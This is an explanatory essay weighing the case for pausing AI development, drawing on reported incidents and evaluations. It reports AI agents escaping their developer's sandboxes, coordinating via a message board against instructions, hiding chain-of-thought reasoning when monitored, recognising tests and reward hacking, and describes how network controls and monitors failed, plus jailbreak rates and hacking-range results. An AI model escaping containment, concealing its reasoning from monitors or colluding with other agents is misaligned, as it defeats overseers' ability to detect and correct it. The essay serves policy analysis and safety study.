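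She judges that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacking of six months earlier to an AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, so her estimate mainly reflects how worried she is. OpenAI's staff also received an alert about the September escape, so visible warnings have continued. But people can count only the incidents they notice, so visible failures don't rule out hidden ones.

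Some evidence also suggests that agents' plans are becoming harder to see. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, GPT-6 Astra can answer a question correctly while filling its chain of thought with unrelated text, which GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to do. In some tests, it hid more of its reasoning when it knew someone was monitoring it. A clean chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than it used to be, though these results don't show that Astra hides misconduct in ordinary work. People have a good chance of finding obvious failures early, but a much worse chance of finding those that agents have a reason to hide, which most worry supporters of a pause.

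### Did the safeguards fail in July, or did OpenAI not use them?

The July attack doesn't prove that engineering can't contain a capable group of agents, because OpenAI had left out several ordinary precautions. It had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning in those tests, and it gave separate agents a shared login. When OpenAI later ran its improved monitors on the records, they raised the alarm at a point in the records more than a day before the breach.

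Other incidents that summer had similar causes. Hindustan Times reports that an outside contractor told Anthropic's models they were in a simulation but left them connected to the real internet. The newspaper interprets Amodei as nearly admitting that the summer's hacking incidents were avoidable errors.

At least one defence worked. Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and stop the activity before OpenAI got in touch, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the tools and standards to protect the country from AI-powered attacks already exist, but that using them has become more urgent.

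The July incident is therefore weak evidence against good safeguards, much as a crash that injures a driver without a seat belt is weak evidence against seat belts. It isn't strong evidence for them either, because some of OpenAI's safeguards were in use and failed. The network controls blocked the agents' direct route to the internet, but the agents then got out through a service with an unknown flaw.

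The September escape is a better test because OpenAI had by then rebuilt much of its security and written a safety case. Two of its safeguards still failed and staff had to stop the run by hand, but the safeguards overall probably kept the failure small.

No evidence could count against the claim that known safeguards are enough if every escape is taken as proof that someone left a gap. A defender of the claim could argue this way about OpenAI, saying that it still hadn't applied its safeguards fully because the network had a gap. A developer can make the claim testable by listing its safeguards beforehand and stating what would count as a failure. OpenAI did something close to this before the September run, and one of its central assumptions turned out to be false.

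Amodei points to commercial aviation, which developed a strong safety culture despite being competitive and complex. The example is encouraging, but airlines had decades to learn from accidents, and an aircraft stays in service for many years. AI developers replace their models within months, so a safeguard that worked on one agent may have to work on a much stronger one less than a year later.

### A hardened network and two new models

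The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, as its hardest hacking test. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no planted route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a security company helped build the network and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The institute gave agents a connection to the network but no login, and told them only to gain administrator control of the research department's systems.

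UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under these conditions. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

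Several conditions helped them:

- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automated protection was running on the network's machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- A set-up error let agents reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

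The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. But the institute regards the result as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved it.

Haigh warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. An earlier evaluation by the security company Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, supports the caution about evasion. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but barely better at evading detection (52% against 51%). It also found that the model's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The UK result may overturn that finding, though the set-up error makes the two hard to compare.

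A company that runs its own agents relies partly on a hardened network to contain them. If an agent can break into such a network from outside, the company shouldn't count on the same kind of barrier to stop it from breaking out. A team that watches for intrusions and responds quickly may now be worth more than another barrier, and Zero Energy had no such team.

### How fast the models are improving

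How long a safeguard stays adequate depends on how fast the models it has to contain improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

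The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, the models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

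The estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, since the answers came from quick informal polls and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

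Still, the finding surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times.

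At twice the old pace, a safeguard that takes a year to develop has to contain a model two years ahead by the old standard. The industry group techUK cites a similar estimate from the UK institute, which found that frontier capabilities now double every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At that rate, capabilities grow eightfold in a year, up from about 2.8-fold.

### What the same models do for defence

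Stronger models also help defenders. One promising use is writing formal proofs that a program has a stated security property. Such a proof covers every input within stated limits, while an ordinary test covers only the inputs it tries. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

Such proofs have usually taken experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. If models can write them much faster, proofs could remove whole classes of the previously unknown flaws that agents used to escape from OpenAI's systems.

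However, a proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size doesn't cover larger inputs, or whether an agent should have access to the program at all. The July agents left their first messages using access OpenAI had given them, so flawless software would not have prevented the message board.

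An NCSC official says in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that the government is using AI to find vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to find. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that Richard Horne, the centre's chief executive, thinks the long-run effect could be positive if technology suppliers use such tools themselves.

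Safeguards inside the models are improving too. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to break its own rules. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Even at the lower rate, someone who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. In December 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the institute's testers needed hours instead of minutes to find a jailbreak that worked generally, but still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

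These figures measure protection against people who misuse a model and are less informative about agents that misbehave without encouragement, as happened in July. Hindustan Times describes an OpenAI method for that problem called confessions. Training rewards the model for completing a task and then, separately, for telling the truth about how it did so. In tests, the confessions were overwhelmingly truthful even when the model had broken rules. It is less clear whether agents that had agreed among themselves to hide something would also confess.

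### Whether safeguards can keep up

If capabilities double every *a* months and safeguards double in strength every *b* months, the gap between them grows over *t* months by a factor of

2^(*t*/*a* − *t*/*b*).

If *a* is four months and *b* is eight, the gap grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year. If both are four months, the gap stays the same. The UK institute has estimated *a*, but *b* is unknown because there is no agreed measure of how strong safeguards are. Claims that safeguards are keeping up, or that they can't, are therefore based on examples.

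Of the two kinds of work, safety work probably benefits less from AI, because more of it consists of slow human steps. Suppose a new safeguard takes ten weeks: five to write and test software, and five for staff to review it, install it and practise using it. If AI makes the software work five times as fast, the whole job still takes six weeks, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, which many will struggle to do however quickly an AI finds the flaw.

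### Whether developers will restrain themselves

OpenAI's halts are the best evidence that they will. No law required the company to stop, and it lost time to its rivals by stopping. OpenAI also has an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it internally.

Competition discourages companies from slowing down. 80,000 Hours notes that every week a company waits gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if every company would prefer a general slowdown, none wants to go first. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. Even with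 those conditions, OpenAI's safety requirements can depend on those of its least careful rival.

The halts are a poor guide to what OpenAI would do under that pressure. Both followed escapes by its own agents, when the company had a reputation to protect and obvious flaws to fix. Stronger evidence would be a developer stopping before anything had gone wrong, while a rival was ahead. Anthropic's postponed pretraining comes closer, since Amodei says no incident caused it, but outsiders can't verify the original date.

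Stopping will also put a company further behind its rivals as AI does more of the research. A company that halts for a month today falls about a month behind. 80,000 Hours argues that the same halt could leave it several months behind if a rival had AI that could do all its research around the clock.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Amodei published his call for a slower pace while METR was measuring the acceleration at his own company. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says in Hindustan Times that companies that want to slow down can simply do so. Anthropic's speed suggests that a chief executive's worries aren't enough to slow a company down. Amodei may still be sincere, since Anthropic would probably move just as fast if no company wanted to slow down first.

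Developers also interpret their own warning signs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold and that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. War on the Rocks warns of "performative restraint", in which companies announce safeguards but still decide how strict those safeguards are. Cotra told Axios that the way out is rules that are enforced uniformly and fairly.

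### How much time a pause would gain

The case for a pause holds only if the pause would gain time and people would use that time well. Governments would also have to be able to enforce it across companies and countries without doing too much harm.

The time a pause gains depends on who stops. If only the leading companies stop, they gain roughly the time it takes everyone else to catch up. UK AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones, and it has since measured smaller gaps. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that the institute thinks open-weight models may reach comparable hacking ability in 2027. A pause by a few American companies would therefore probably delay the spread of that ability by months at most.

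A worldwide limit on computing power would gain more, but its effect would wear off. 80,000 Hours compares it to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. If better methods tripled what developers could get from the same computation each year, then after two years under a fixed limit they could train a model that would have needed nine times the limit at the start. Companies that kept buying chips could also make a sudden jump when the limit ended. A halt that covered research would avoid both problems, but it would be much harder to verify.

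### Whether people would use the time well

Some opponents of a pause argue that people learn to build safeguards by working with current models. Before 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like today's language models to study, so they mostly worked on theory and small experiments. A pause would leave researchers studying a fixed set of models that slowly became less like the ones built afterward. Safety and capability research are also hard to separate, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful.

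This is why some people want to pause at the last possible moment, with the most advanced models available for safety research. Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, responded shortly before the July attack that nobody can stop at a precise moment, because stopping takes time and development continues in the meantime. Some models already seem somewhat dangerous, she says, and people can't tell how dangerous the newest ones are. Waiting until everyone is confident of the danger would therefore mean starting the pause very late.

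METR's estimate strengthens Grace's reply. If governments need a year to arrange a pause, Anthropic's models could advance as much in that year as they used to in two. Current models also give researchers plenty to work on, because they already cheat, cooperate against instructions and recognise tests. Her reply doesn't settle how much of that work would carry over to stronger models.

OpenAI's experience supports both sides. It used its first halt to rebuild its sandboxes and monitoring, which would have been hard with the largest runs under way. After training resumed, an agent found a gap that the rebuilding had missed. A longer halt might have given staff time to find it, or they might have needed a running agent to discover it.

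### Who could enforce it

Competition law complicates even a voluntary slowdown by American companies. Amodei argues that they need a waiver because regulators could otherwise treat a joint slowdown as illegal collusion, while Altman thinks they can begin without one. The US government could order these companies to stop, but Trump opposes a slowdown and says only China would benefit.

An agreement with China would be harder still. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of copying its models' answers. It also describes a popular Chinese post, supposedly by a DeepSeek engineer, that compares superintelligence at Anthropic to an atomic bomb in Hitler's hands. Each side would want proof that the other had stopped.

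Advanced chips are the most promising thing to monitor, because few companies can make them and training a leading model takes an enormous number of them. One proposal is to sell every AI training chip with a second system that records how the owner uses the chip. Installing these systems would take time, and developers would have a reason to hide chips that lacked them.

Inspectors would need to monitor research as well as chips, since better methods can make up for less computation. METR's work at Anthropic shows that this is partly feasible. With training data, internal test scores and about 15 interviews, outsiders could estimate how fast a company was progressing, and an agreement on pacing would need that estimate. But Anthropic had invited METR and could withhold or redact whatever it chose. Treaty inspectors would need a right to enter, which governments may refuse to grant to a rival's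 inspectors.

Weak enforcement of a pause could be worse than none. If only careful developers stopped, the careless ones would eventually have the strongest models.

### What it would cost, and whether it would end

Most people would lose little immediately from a pause. As 80,000 Hours points out, everyone could keep using today's models and finding new uses for them. The larger loss would be the benefits of stronger models, including better defences. If open-weight models reach Astra's hacking ability in 2027, the health-device company would face stronger attackers while its own suppliers were paused.

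Whether the cost of a halt is acceptable depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks the alternative is. If a halt costs *C* and a catastrophe would cost *L*, the halt is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than *C*/*L*. If a one-year halt costs 2% of a year's world output and a catastrophe would cost fifty years of output, the halt needs to lower the probability by only 0.04 percentage points. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade, so he could accept a far more expensive halt. But a halt that hands the lead to less careful developers could raise the probability of catastrophe, and then it would not be worthwhile even if it cost nothing.

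A short halt might also become permanent. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), cites the bans on human cloning and on editing inherited human genes, which may never end. He is unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but sees a considerable chance that society would in effect ban AI indefinitely. Others add that regulators are blamed for accidents but get little credit for benefits, so they have no reason to let development resume.

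Grace addresses a related worry that society has only so much willingness to pause and might waste it by starting early. She thinks a first pause would make later ones easier, because governments would have built the machinery and the public would have seen that institutions can shape technology. If she is right, a government could also worry less about ending a pause, because it could impose another. However, the same machinery would make it easier to extend the first pause. A first pause also might not build public support for later ones. Governments learned a lot from the Covid lockdowns, but many people came away more opposed to another lockdown.

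One attraction of a conditional limit is that stating in advance what would end the halt would make it less likely to become permanent. Someone would then have to judge whether the developer had met the condition. As long as models can recognise safety tests, a strict judge might never let development resume, and a lenient one might let it resume too soon.

### Where the sides disagree

The premises of the engineering argument support different remedies if they fail, so people who reject it don't all have to want a pause:

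| If this is false | The remedy it supports |
|---|---|
| Developers will apply safeguards without an outside limit | A law that requires the safeguards, possibly with no limit on pace |
| Safeguards can improve as fast as capabilities | A slower pace, so that safeguards can catch up |
| Known safeguards would prevent or contain the failures | A halt to the work they can't contain, until better ones exist |
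| People can find dangerous failures in time | A halt well before dangerous capabilities appear, because tests might not reveal them |

Huang differs from Amodei and Altman mainly over whether safeguards can keep up without delays. Amodei and the MIRI researchers agree that safeguards can't keep up at the present pace. They disagree about enforcement, since Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and the MIRI researchers think a coalition led by the United States and China could verify one. They also disagree about how much another year or two of alignment research would achieve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan differ from both Amodei and the MIRI researchers over how quickly stronger models lead to greater harm, and so put more weight on helping society withstand failures.

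None of them thinks today's safeguards are good enough to leave as they are. They also all need better evidence of safety than current tests provide. Huang would need it to show that carrying on is safe, and the MIRI researchers would need it to know when their halt could end.
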